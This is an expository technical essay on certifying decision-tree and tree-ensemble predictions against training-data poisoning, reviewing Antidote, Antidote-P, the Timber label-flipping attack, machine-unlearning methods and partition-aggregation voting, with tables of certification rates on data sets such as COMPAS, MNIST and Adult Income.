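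### Thresholds created by missing points

The soundness proof assumes that the learner chooses from the same list of predicates on every data set. Flipping labels can't change that list, because it doesn't change any feature values. But if the learner takes its thresholds from the data, a point missing from the training set could have added a new threshold to the list.

In the hiring example, a missing record can change the recommendation. Suppose the learner uses each score in the data as a possible threshold, and the new applicant has a score of 4. The original tree splits at score ≤ 3 and recommends hiring. Now suppose the data lacked a rejected applicant who also scored 4. With that record restored, the learner can split at score ≤ 4, which has a split score of 1.6, while the split score for score ≤ 3 rises to 2.67. The learner chooses score ≤ 4, which puts the new applicant in a group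 with five rejections and no hires, so the recommendation changes to "reject".

If the learner used only the original list of thresholds, it would recommend hiring this applicant whichever single record was missing. An analysis that considered only that list could therefore certify a prediction that one missing record would change.

The paper doesn't discuss thresholds that come from added points. According to a footnote, the implementation considers every split that divides the data differently, and would treat score ≤ 3 and score ≤ 4 as a single split. According to the appendix, each distinct feature value gives the algorithm one more predicate to check. Neither passage covers what happens to an input that lies between two thresholds that the implementation treats as one.

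Antidote's symbolic ranges would handle the example above. The range [3, 5) includes the threshold 4, and an input of 4 gets the result "maybe", so the analysis follows both branches. The score bounds remain valid for every threshold in the range because they depend only on the number of original points on each side and the number that may be missing. But a missing point could also lie below the lowest original value or above the highest, and the learner might then separate it from all the original data. A complete treatment would need an extra range at each end of every numerical feature.

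## How much poisoning has been proved harmless?

In tests on real data, the two tools have certified many predictions against errors in a few tenths of a percent of the training set, and some against errors in 1% or more. Most of these proofs are for trees of depth one or two. The figures date from 2020 and 2021.

### Antidote on flowers, tumours and handwritten digits

Drews and colleagues evaluated Antidote on five data sets, with trees of depth one to four. Iris contains measurements of three species of flower. Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer are used to classify tumours as cancerous or not. The other two contain the MNIST ones and sevens, one with the original grey-scale pixels (values from 0 to 255) and the other with every pixel turned black or white. Drews and colleagues describe the trees' accuracy on test data as reasonably high. *Certifying Robustness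 to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* reports an accuracy of 97.4% for the black-and-white digits at depth two.

For each data set and depth, Drews and colleagues looked for the largest budget at which Antidote could still certify any test input. They started with a budget of one and tried every input. They then kept doubling the budget, each time retrying only the inputs that had just been certified, until every input failed. Finally, they ran a binary search between the last two budgets to find the limit.

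An attempt failed if the analysis was inconclusive, ran out of memory or took more than an hour. A low certification rate can therefore mean that the predictions are fragile, that the intervals are loose or just that the computation is slow.

The main results are for the grey-scale digits, where Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images at depth two with a budget of 64, or about 0.5% of the training images. The proofs took about 800 seconds each on average, and each one covered about 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the predicted label would not change with a budget of 192, or about 1.5% of the data. If the 100 images are a random sample, the certified share of all 2,163 test images could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 48%.

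*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* reports that Antidote-P needs much less time and memory for the black-and-white MNIST digits than for the grey-scale version. The number of predicates probably explains most of this difference. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the black-and-white version has at most 784 predicates. In the grey-scale version, each pixel can have up to 255 thresholds, which makes up to about 200,000 predicates. The analysis has to score all of them and is likely to keep more after selection.

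On Iris, a depth-one tree has only two leaves, so it can't predict all three species. The best split isolates *Iris setosa* and leaves the other two species together in almost equal numbers. A few deletions can reverse the majority in the mixed leaf, so no sound tool could certify inputs that reach that leaf except at very small budgets. The tree also mislabels most of the test flowers there. The full data set has 50 flowers of each species, so whichever of the two is more common in the training set is less common in the test set. A second split separates these two species well. Deeper trees are usually harder to certify, but on Iris the predictions become more stable when the depth goes from one to two.

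### Certification rates for wrong labels and missing data

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* tests Antidote-P on four data sets. Three are used to predict people's earnings (Adult Income), whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS), and drug use from personality traits (Drug Consumption). The fourth is the black-and-white version of the MNIST digits. For each data set, the paper uses the smallest tree depth at which one more level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%.

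| Data set | Training records | Depth | Accuracy | 0.2% of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 83% | 65 |
| MNIST | 13,007 | 2 | 97% | 26 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 64% | 9 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 76% | 2 or 3 |

The paper gives budgets as percentages of the training set. The next table shows the share of test inputs that Antidote-P certified when that percentage of labels might be wrong or that percentage of records might be missing. A dash means the analysis needed more than the available 96 GB of memory.

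| Bias model | Budget | Drug Consumption | MNIST | Adult Income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.05% | 94.5 | 100 | 95.8 | 81.9 |
| | 0.1% | 94.5 | 95 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| | 0.2% | 94.5 | 88 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| | 0.4% | 92.1 | 70 | 34.8 | 20.6 |
| | 0.7% | 85.1 | 63 | – | 3.0 |
| | 1.0% | 7.1 | 38 | – | 3.0 |
| Missing data | 0.05% | 94.5 | 100 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| | 0.1% | 94.5 | 100 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
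| | 0.2% | 94.5 | 93 | 72.8 | 52.9 |
| | 0.4% | 94.5 | 88 | 60.9 | 45.3 |
| | 0.7% | 85.1 | 85 | – | 9.3 |
| | 1.0% | 85.1 | 68 | – | 9.2 |

(These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes disagree with its text. For example, the text gives 98.8% for Adult Income with 0.05% of records missing, but in the table that figure belongs to a targeted model.)

The percentages make the results for small data sets look stronger than they are. With 0.2% of labels wrong, Antidote-P certifies 94.5% of inputs on Drug Consumption and only 70.2% on Adult Income. That 0.2% is two or three labels in Drug Consumption and 65 in Adult Income. An attacker who can submit a fixed number of records is a much greater threat to the smaller data set.

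The MNIST results are also strong in absolute terms. Antidote-P certifies 88% of the digits against 26 wrong labels and 38% against 130. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* describes an image of a zero that a linear classifier would label as a four if two of its thousands of training labels were changed. This example shows that a prediction about a handwritten digit can depend on very few labels, but it doesn't show that trees are safer in general, because the model and the digits are different.

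Some rates fall abruptly. On Drug Consumption, the rate drops from 85.1% to 7.1% when the budget rises from 0.7% to 1.0%, an increase of only about four wrong labels. Some values also recur across budgets and bias models, such as 81.9% on COMPAS. Both patterns follow from the depth of the trees. At depth one, the result for an input depends only on which side of each surviving predicate it falls on, so inputs that fall on the same sides are either all certified or all uncertified. If one more predicate survives selection, a large group can lose its certificates at once.

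### How the kind of error matters

Wrong labels do more damage than missing records. On MNIST, the rate is 88% whether 0.2% of labels are wrong or 0.4% of records are missing. On COMPAS, it is 81.9% whether 0.05% of labels are wrong or 0.1% of records are missing. This factor of two matches the final vote, in which a flipped label counts twice. It isn't exact in general, because the errors also affect the choice of split.

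Flipping a label has the same effect as removing a record and adding a copy with the other label. A model that allows 0.1% missing data and 0.1% fake data therefore covers everything that 0.1% label flipping does, along with many other changes. On COMPAS, the rate is 71.5% for the flips and 52.9% for the broader model, so knowing that the features are right and only the labels are in doubt raises the rate by almost 19 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 50.5% for the broader model, but the table lists that figure under missing data combined with flips.) The two rates are close on the other data sets, at 72.9% and 72.8% on Adult Income and 95% and 93% on MNIST.

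A targeted model, which allows label errors only within one group, can raise the certification rate more. For COMPAS, the model allows errors only among Black defendants with positive labels, meaning that the data record them as having reoffended. With up to 0.2% of labels wrong, the rate rises from 47.8% to 71.5%, which the untargeted model reaches only with half as many errors. At 1%, it rises from 3.0% to 24.2%. For Adult Income, allowing errors only among women with negative labels raises the rate at 0.4% from 34.8% to 71.0%. It also lets the analysis finish at 1%, where it certifies 25.8% of inputs.

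### The price of a deeper tree

The paper also varies the depth on the two smaller data sets, again with wrong labels:

| Labels that may be wrong | COMPAS, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Drug Consumption, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71.5 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 94.5 | 83.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 47.8 | 27.7 | 23.9 | 94.5 | 55.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 85.1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
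| 1.0% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

On Drug Consumption, 0.1% of the training set is about one record. At depth three, then, Antidote-P fails to certify more than 90% of inputs against one wrong label, or two if the budget was rounded up. Abstract interpretation isn't necessary at that scale, because a computer could get the exact answer by retraining the small tree on every possible training set. There are 1,263 of these with at most one flipped label and fewer than 800,000 with at most two.

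By the paper's own rule, a second level improves accuracy on these data sets by no more than 1%, so a user who wants certificates has good reason to keep the tree at depth one. The choice is harder when accurate classification requires a deeper tree.

Running time is a further limit on Adult Income, where it rises steeply with the number of labels that may be wrong. At 0.4%, analysing an input takes 77 seconds and 1.3 GB for missing data, compared with 810 seconds and 9.7 GB for wrong labels. According to the paper, bias models with lower certification rates tend to need more time and memory. This makes sense, since each extra predicate that remains after selection adds another case to analyse and another chance for the predicted labels to differ.

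These times are for a single input. Adult Income's standard test set has 16,281 people, so at 810 seconds each, analysing them all would take one processor about five months. But each input can be analysed independently, and the paper's experiments ran on many machines in parallel.

### Why some data sets are harder to certify

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* suggests that the differences between data sets come from how cleanly the best first split separates the classes. It reports a normalised score for that split. With two classes, the score runs from 0 for a perfect split to 0.5 for a useless one. COMPAS has the worst score at 0.45, followed by Drug Consumption at 0.35 and Adult Income at 0.30. When even the best split is poor, a small change in the data is more likely to make another split look better.

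This fits the low rates on COMPAS but doesn't explain why Drug Consumption does better than Adult Income in the main results. Depth confounds that comparison, because the Adult Income trees have two levels and the Drug Consumption trees have one. At depth two with 0.2% of labels wrong, the rates are 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS, which is the order the split scores predict. But at 0.1%, Drug Consumption is ahead of Adult Income again, by 83.8% to 72.9%. Separation seems to matter, but three data sets are too few to show how much.

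The split score also suggests which step of the analysis fails. If both sides of a split were equally mixed, a normalised score of 0.45 would mean a majority of about 66% on each side. Suppose that half the COMPAS data reach one leaf and that 1% of all the labels are wrong, all of them in that leaf. Correcting them would reduce the majority from 66% to 64% at worst, so the final vote under the best split would not change. Yet Antidote-P certifies only 3% of inputs at this budget. Most of the failures therefore probably come from other predicates that survive selection and send the input to a leaf with a narrower or opposite majority. The rates alone don't show how many of those predicates the learner could choose.

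### Differences between demographic groups

On COMPAS, certification rates differ sharply by race. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* reports that when up to 0.4% of labels may be wrong, or about 18 records, Antidote-P certifies predictions for 50.4% of white women, 38.8% of white men and no Black people. The same predicate is the best split for every group, but it separates the classes better for white women than for Black people (normalised scores of 0.41 and 0.46, where lower is better). The paper concludes that these trees' predictions about Black people are more likely to be vulnerable to biased data, though it notes that the difference in split scores could come from how the data were sampled or from real differences between the populations.

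The gap could also come from imprecision in the analysis. To check this, the paper randomly changes training labels and looks for changes that alter a prediction. With 3% of labels flipped, it finds such changes for 27% of the white men and 29% of the white women, but for 37% of the Black men and half of the Black women. This is evidence that at least part of the gap is real. But the test used only 100 people, so each group is small, and the rates above were measured at a much smaller budget of 0.4%.

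The rate of exactly zero suggests that loose intervals may also contribute, although the paper doesn't make this argument. COMPAS trees have depth one here, so Antidote-P gives the same verdict to people who fall on the same side of every surviving predicate. It can certify half the white women and no Black people only if no Black person in the test set matches those women on all the surviving predicates. This would be very unlikely unless one of the predicates tests race or something very close to it. If such a predicate survives and the labels on its Black side are almost evenly balanced, a few wrong labels could reverse the majority there. Antidote-P could not then certify any Black person, even if the learner would never choose that predicate.

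The results for the targeted models fit this explanation. When only the positive labels of Black defendants may be wrong, Antidote-P certifies about 50% of each group at a budget of 0.4%. From 1.1% to at least 10.8%, however, it certifies 32.9% of white people and no Black people. No white person's label can change under this model, so the white side of a split on race would stay the same at any budget. The paper says it is unclear whether the gap between the groups comes from the data or from the imprecision of the analysis.

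The gap almost disappears under the opposite assumption, that some white defendants were wrongly labeled negative. Black men, among the least robust groups in the untargeted test, then have the highest certification rate. Both targeted models represent unequal policing, as either too many convictions of Black people or too few of white people. The choice between them largely determines which group's predictions appear more reliable. The paper calls for more experiments, including some with other splits of the data into training and test sets.

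The differences are much smaller on Adult Income. The rate for Black men is about five percentage points lower than for the other groups, and the rate for white women drops below the others by a similar amount at larger budgets. On Drug Consumption, men and women have similar rates. The paper doesn't compare racial groups there because more than 91% of the people in the data are white.

### Certifiers since 2021

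No later tool appears to certify a standard, unmodified tree learner against poisoning. Drews and colleagues' shorter 2023 account of Antidote repeats the original headline figures and refers readers to Antidote-P for other kinds of poisoning. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack on tree learners, not a way to certify them.

Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, wrote that they knew of no strong guarantees for single trees. They read Antidote's results as showing that four poisoned points are often enough to remove all its guarantees at depth four. Their algorithm, PrivaTree, changes the learner by adding carefully chosen randomness when it selects splits and labels leaves, so that no single training record can have much effect on the probability of any outcome.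 This property, called differential privacy, limits how far a given number of poisoned records can lower the tree's expected accuracy. Unlike a certificate, this limit applies to average performance and doesn't guarantee that a particular input will keep its label.

Other researchers have since studied different models. *Abstract Gradient Training* covers models that learn by gradient descent, which excludes ordinary decision trees. Meyer and colleagues extended the definition of robustness to numerical predictions, such as a salary. Under their definition, a prediction is robust if no plausible training set could change it by more than a chosen amount.

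Exact answers are now possible for some models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives an efficient way to find the smallest number of training-label flips that would change a prediction by a very wide, two-class neural network. It analyses the network as a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model. Under suitable training settings, the prediction is then the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, starting with the largest contribution, until the sign changes.

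In a decision tree, the same reasoning works only after the splits are fixed, because a flipped label can also move the splits.

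## How close are the proofs to the true limits?

For the input 5 in the 13-point example, the true limit is a budget of three, but the published formulas can't prove the prediction safe even for a budget of one. On real data, nobody can find the true limit by checking every training set, so it is usually unclear whether a failed proof reflects a fragile prediction or a loose analysis. A counterexample, meaning an allowed training set that changes the label, shows that the prediction is fragile and that no sound tool could have certified it.

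### Random search on COMPAS

The random search in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* compared demographic groups on COMPAS, but it also gives overall figures. For the 100 test inputs, it tried 10,000 training sets with randomly flipped labels at each of four budgets. The next table combines the results with the certification rates for trees of depth one.

| Labels that may be wrong | Number of labels | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided |
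|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23 | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 46 | 3.0% | 15% | 82.0% |
| 2% | 93 | 0 to 3.0% | 27% | 70.0 to 73.0% |
| 3% | 139 | 0 | 32% | 68.0% |

(The paper gives the undecided share only for 0.5% and 3%, and the latter implies that nothing is certified at 3%. The range at 2% follows because a certification rate can't rise with the budget.)

At a budget of 0.5%, the share of predictions that are truly robust could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 96%. These bounds are approximate, because finding four counterexamples among 100 random inputs is compatible with a true counterexample rate of 1% to 10%. At a budget of 3%, about a third of the predictions are definitely fragile, and it is unknown whether the rest are robust.

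Random flips are a weak attack, so the true number of fragile predictions is probably higher. Consider a leaf that holds half of the 4,629 training records, with an almost even vote. I calculate from the sampling formulas that flipping 139 random labels typically moves the lead by about 16 votes, because most of the flips fall outside the leaf or cancel out. The largest shift in 10,000 trials might be about 60 votes. An attacker who flipped 139 labels of the same class in that leaf would move the lead by 278.

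Random flips are no better at changing the split. In data with two classes, flipping a random fraction f of the labels multiplies the Gini gain of every split by (1 − 2f)² on average, so the ranking of the splits stays the same apart from chance variation. The search is likely to succeed only where two splits are almost tied or a leaf's vote is almost even. The paper recommends more intelligent ways to find counterexamples.

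### An attack that chooses its labels

Timber, the attack by Calzavara and colleagues, chooses which labels to flip and is based on a greedy method. In each round of that method, the attacker tries flipping each training label in turn, retraining the model each time, and keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most. This method is slow, since 5,000 training points and 500 flips could require training 2.5 million trees.

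Timber produces the same accuracy loss with less retraining. At each node, it records which training points are stable, meaning that flipping any one of their labels alone wouldn't change the node's best split. This is quick to work out because there are only four kinds of flip to consider for a given split, depending on whether the label is positive or negative and whether the point goes left or right. To test a flip, Timber follows the point down from the root and retrains only the part of the tree below the first node where the point isn't stable. On the Spambase email dataset, this cuts the attack time from almost seven hours to about three. A variant that ends each round at the first harmful flip takes 15 minutes but usually does less damage.

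Calzavara and colleagues tested budgets from 1% to 10% of the training set, which they consider the upper limit for a realistic attack. They flipped labels only in the positive class. These are the results for Timber at 10%:

| Data set | Labels flipped (approx.) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 530 | 96% | 88% |
| Wine | 520 | 99% | 86% |
| Spambase | 370 | 94% | 81% |
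| Breast Cancer | 45 | 96% | 71% |

These models are random forests of 7 to 15 trees, with depth limits between 7 and 20. Antidote's evaluation covers only single trees of depth four or less, so the table can't show how loose Antidote's certificates are.

Even for the same model, accuracy loss and certification rates would measure different things. Timber has to find one poisoned training set that harms many predictions. A certificate shows that no poisoned training set can change the prediction for one input, and the attacker may use a different set against each input. For example, the 32 predictions that random search broke on COMPAS may have needed many different sets of flips. If different predictions break under different flips, an attacker could change any one of them without lowering overall accuracy much.

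The accuracy lost to an attack and the share of inputs a tool certifies limit each other. If an attack lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, it must have changed at least 25% of the predictions, so no sound tool could certify more than 75% of those inputs at the attack's budget. Conversely, if a tool certifies 70% of inputs, no attack within the budget can change more than 30% of the predictions.

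To test a certificate for one input, an attack would have to aim at that input's label. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on specific predictions to future work. A greedy search would need a better guide than the label itself, which often stays the same until the last change. In the 13-point example, the four deletions that change the label for the input 5 are the white points at 7, 8, 9 and 10. This is how they affect the two splits that matter:

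| Points deleted | Score of x ≤ 3 | Score of x ≤ 10 | Difference | Label for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.11 | 2.83 | White |
| 7 | 5.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 | White |
| 7, 8 | 4.36 | 2.86 | 1.50 | White |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3.17 | 2.67 | 0.50 | White |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.50 | 2.40 | −0.90 | Black |

A search that checks only the label gets no guidance from the first three deletions, but a search that always makes the deletion that most reduces the difference finds this attack. (These calculations are new.) On real data, the search could try each split that would give the input a different label. It could still miss attacks, but any attack it found would be a genuine counterexample.

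### How often do splits change?

Another way to judge whether trees are fragile is to look at how often their splits change. Researchers have studied the instability of tree learners since at least the 1990s. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) attributes part of the high variance of decision trees to how strongly the splits depend on the training sample, and cites research showing that variation in thresholds accounts for a significant part of trees' prediction error. But this variance describes how a model changes from one random sample to another. Two such samples may share few points, whereas a poisoning budget of 0.1% leaves almost all the data unchanged.

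Research on machine unlearning comes closer to the question. It aims to remove people's data from a trained model, usually for privacy, without retraining the model from scratch. Brophy and Lowd (2021) introduce DaRE forests in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*. Each tree stores the counts needed to score its candidate splits. After a deletion, the program updates the counts at each node along the affected path and checks whether another split now scores better there. If so, it retrains the part of the tree below that node.

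Brophy and Lowd measured how many deletions their program could make in the time it takes to retrain the whole forest once. Across 14 data sets, the average was 257 for randomly chosen points, in the version without completely random splits. When an adversary instead picked whichever of 1,000 random candidates would force the most retraining for each deletion, the average fell to 52. So most deletions leave most of the forest intact, but some force far more retraining than others, and an attacker would look for those.

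Retraining also becomes more common deeper in the trees, where each node has fewer points. Brophy and Lowd expect the best split near the root to beat the second best by a margin too large for a single point to overturn. The pattern is consistent with the fall in Antidote-P's certification rates with depth, and suggests that some of that fall reflects real fragility.

However, these figures measure the amount of retraining, not the number of changed splits or labels. DaRE also considers only a random selection of features and thresholds at each node, so each split competes with fewer alternatives than in Antidote's learner. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *DYNFRS* that extremely randomised trees, which also consider few thresholds, are less sensitive to deletions because they have fewer candidates. DaRE's results may therefore understate how often an ordinary tree would change.

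HedgeCut, the fast removal system mentioned earlier, identifies stable (or "robust") splits in advance. For other splits, according to Wang and colleagues, it keeps an alternative subtree ready and switches to it if necessary. It supports removing only about 0.1% of the data.

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) proposes a related test for boosted trees, which are trained in sequence to correct earlier errors. The test's formula uses the share of the data that changes but not which points change. It is useful for predicting how much retraining ordinary updates will need, but an attacker could choose atypical points.

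The earlier results on split scores give a simple worst-case test for Antidote's learner. A deletion never raises a split's score and lowers it by at most 2, so with a budget of n, another split can replace the best one only if its score is at most 2n higher. In the 13-point example with a budget of one, this leaves only the splits from x ≤ 9 to x ≤ 12. White leads by at least three in every leaf that the input 5 could reach, so the prediction is safe. The test proves this where the published intervals fail to, but at a budget of two it no longer rules out any split.

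In the same example, deleting one training point can change which split the learner chooses, but deleting any three leaves the predicted label unchanged. Counting changed splits would therefore overstate how fragile this prediction is.

The methods also offer different guarantees:

| Method | Training sets considered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote certificate | Every set within the budget | One input keeps its label |
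| HedgeCut's robust split | Sets with up to a fixed number of deletions | One node keeps its split |
| DaRE deletion | The set left after the requested deletions | The updated forest is equivalent to a retrained one |
| Timber | The label flips it tries | One attack causes a certain loss of accuracy |

DaRE guarantees what *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls exact unlearning, meaning that the updated model has the same probability distribution as one trained without the deleted data. This is useful once someone knows which points to remove, while a certificate is for cases where nobody does.

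### What would an exact answer take?

An exact tool would either prove a prediction robust or produce a counterexample. With a budget of one, retraining on every possible change is often enough. For COMPAS, covering every single flip would take only 4,630 trees. Comparing the results with Antidote-P's certificates would show exactly how many robust predictions it fails to certify at that budget. Timber's record of stable points could make this faster, but only for one flip, because points that are stable individually may change a split together, as the four deletions in the 13-point example do.

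For larger budgets, an exact tool has to reason about groups of points. The rest of this section is a new analysis of that problem, for deletions and a fixed list of predicates. At depth one, take a predicate φ and ask whether some set of deletions meets three conditions:

- It deletes at most n points.
- It leaves φ with a score at least as low as every other predicate's.
- It leaves the input's side of φ without a clear majority for the original label.

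The prediction is robust if no such set exists for any φ, and any such set is a counterexample. Antidote's analysis is looser because it checks these conditions separately.

With a single numerical feature, an exact method can be reasonably efficient. The method first fixes how many white and black points to delete on each side of the threshold φ. These counts determine φ's score, the vote on the input's side, and the totals for the whole data set, so the score of any other threshold depends only on how many white and black points are missing to its left. A program can scan the data from left to right, keeping a list of the possible pairs of counts and discarding any pair that would let another threshold beat φ. At a budget of 64, the list never has more than 2,145 pairs. The program has to repeat the scan for each φ and each choice of fixed counts, but the total work grows only polynomially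 with the budget.

This method fails with many features, because each deleted point affects the counts for all of them. Certifying a greedy learner exactly is hard, even at depth one. Wang and colleagues mention that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but that result doesn't apply here because a greedy learner doesn't look for an optimal tree.

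The proof uses hitting set, a standard NP-hard problem. Given several groups of people, the task is to choose at most n people so that every group includes at least one of them. The proof turns this into a question about poisoning by creating one white training point for each person, one predicate for each group, and one further predicate φ. In this dataset, every predicate puts only white points on one side, and all the black points plus some white ones on the other. The all-white side adds nothing to the score, so the best predicate is the one with the fewest white points on its mixed side.

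φ puts every person's point on its mixed side. A group's predicate puts that group's members on its pure side and everyone else on its mixed side. The construction adds white filler points, all on φ's pure side, so that each group's predicate has exactly one fewer white point on its mixed side than φ has, and therefore beats φ. Deleting a member of the group removes a white point from φ's mixed side but not from the group's, so the two tie. Deleting anyone else removes a white point from both mixed sides, and deleting filler or black points doesn't help φ. The learner can therefore choose φ only if the deleted points include a member of every group.

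The last step is to choose an input that falls on the pure side of every group's predicate but on the mixed side of φ, and to add enough points that n deletions can't empty a pure side or overturn the black majority on φ's mixed side. The input's label can then change exactly when the hitting-set problem has a solution. So a fast tool that always gave the right answer would solve hitting set efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This supports Drews and colleagues' description of their method as "necessarily incomplete", at least for a tool that must be fast on every data set.

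Real data may be much easier than these artificial cases. Points with the same label that fall on the same side of every predicate are interchangeable, so a program needs to decide only how many to change in each group. COMPAS, for example, has at most 53 predicates. Flipping labels doesn't change how many points fall on each side of a predicate, so each split score is a quadratic function of the number of flips. A general-purpose optimisation program might solve many of these cases exactly, but neither Antidote paper reports trying one.

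Greater depth makes the problem harder because the same changes have to produce a sequence of splits. With 53 predicates, there are up to 2,809 possible sequences at depth two and about 7.9 million at depth four. For each sequence, the program has to find one set of changes that makes the first predicate the best split on the full data, the second the best split on the points that remain, and so on, and that also changes the final vote. A change that helps at the root may fall outside the input's branch and be useless further down, so an exact tool would have to track how the attacker divides the budget between these tasks.

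## Can forests of trees be given stronger guarantees?

People who want accurate predictions from decision trees usually combine many of them. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data, lets it consider only random subsets of the features, and takes a majority vote. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Antidote and Antidote-P cover neither method.

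In the usual random forest, each tree is trained on a sample of N points drawn with replacement from the N training points. A given point appears in a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 63%. One planted point therefore appears in the samples of most trees, so counting the trees it could affect gives no guarantee. A sample can also contain several copies of the same planted point, so deleting it once from the data can remove several points from that tree's training set. Fixing the random seed doesn't help much, because removing one record renumbers the others and can change which ones the sampler draws.

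If the samples were fixed, an analyst could certify each tree separately. The forest's label would be safe whenever more than half the trees were certified for it at the required budget. But forests normally use deep trees, which are the hardest to certify.

Boosting causes a different problem. Removing one point can change the values in the first tree's leaves, which changes the errors that the second tree is trained to correct. Hundreds of the second tree's target values may therefore change slightly. An abstract training set ⟨T, n⟩ can describe missing points but not small changes to the targets of the remaining points. An analysis would need an interval for every target, and those intervals would probably widen with each new tree.

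### Letting separate models vote

Changing the learner makes a guarantee easier to get. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. A hash function assigns each record to a part by computing a number from that record alone, so adding or removing one record doesn't move the others. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects one model and can change at most one vote.

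Suppose there are 21 models, of which 16 vote white and five vote black. Every vote that switches reduces white's lead by two. After five switches white still wins by 11 to 10, and a sixth would reverse the result, so the certified budget is five. In general, with two classes, an odd number of models T and v votes for the winner, the budget is

R = v − (T + 1)/2

With more classes, it is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.)

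This argument does not depend on how the models work, so each "model" can be an entire random forest or boosted ensemble. Training must be deterministic, which can be ensured by fixing the random seed for each part. The parts must also stay independent. For instance, rescaling every feature by its average over the whole data set would let one planted record influence every model.

The number of models limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of T models gives a budget of only (T − 1)/2, so a budget of 64 requires at least 129 models. Dividing the 13,007 MNIST ones and sevens among 129 models leaves about 100 images for each. Changing a label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels. Otherwise it may count as two, because the record can leave one part and join another.

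Like a single-tree certificate, the guarantee covers inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such a guarantee protects against backdoor attacks only if the trigger would fail without any poisoned training data.

### Certified results for boosted trees

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) extends voting to numerical predictions. The ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions, which stays below an upper limit as long as more than half the predictions do. Each model in effect votes on whether the answer is below that limit. A second vote handles the lower limit, and the guarantee uses the smaller of the two votes' budgets.

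For three of the six data sets, the models are boosted trees built with XGBoost. One task is to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, from about 2,600 training records. A prediction counts as certified only if it is guaranteed to stay within 15% of the true price, so the figures below measure accuracy as well as robustness. The figures cover any mixture of inserted and deleted records.

| Number of models | Records per model | 1 change | 20 changes | 40 changes |
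|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 104 | 82.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | about 21 | 70.4% | 44.9% | 2.5% |
| 251 | about 10 | 63.1% | 51.8% | 37.1% |

A single XGBoost model trained on all the data predicts 90.4% of house prices to within 15%, but with no guarantee against poisoning. Dividing the data among 251 models loses more than a quarter of those correct predictions but certifies 37.1% of test houses against changes to about 1.5% of the training records. The trade-off is similar for life expectancy. A single model predicts 92.7% of test cases to within three years, while 201 models certify 62.9% against one change and 46.6% against 30.

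These percentages aren't comparable with Antidote's, because the tasks differ and Antidote also certifies wrong predictions. But they show that boosted trees can have non-trivial guarantees without any analysis of how boosting works.

Dividing the features is another option. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives each model a different group of features, so that an attacker who controls a few features can affect only a few votes. Its regression experiments use boosted trees from the LightGBM library.

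Training an ensemble's forests on separate data does not by itself provide a robustness certificate. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) train up to 21 random forests on disjoint parts of the training set and let them vote. They then corrupt randomly chosen labels or features and measure the loss of accuracy. Random label flips badly damage an ordinary forest, and even their smallest ensemble gives some protection. But these experiments measure only average accuracy under random corruption, and a deliberate attacker could do more damage.

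Their way of dividing the data also weakens the guarantee that voting would normally provide. They hash the records into groups, then deal each group's records out to the forests in turn to equalise the training sets. An inserted record can shift every later record in its group to a different forest, so one insertion could affect all the votes. Flipping a label doesn't move any records, because the hash uses only the features. The standard argument would therefore still apply to label flips, but with 21 forests it could never certify more than ten flips.

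### Adding tree certificates to the vote

A certificate for a model can show that changing its vote takes more than one change to its training data, whereas counting votes alone treats one change as always enough. If the tree trained on one part keeps its label under any r deletions, an attacker needs at least r + 1 deletions to change its vote.

Consider seven trees, of which six vote white. The vote alone gives a budget of two, since the attacker must switch three votes. Now suppose Antidote certifies the six white votes as follows:

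| Tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum cost of changing its vote | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

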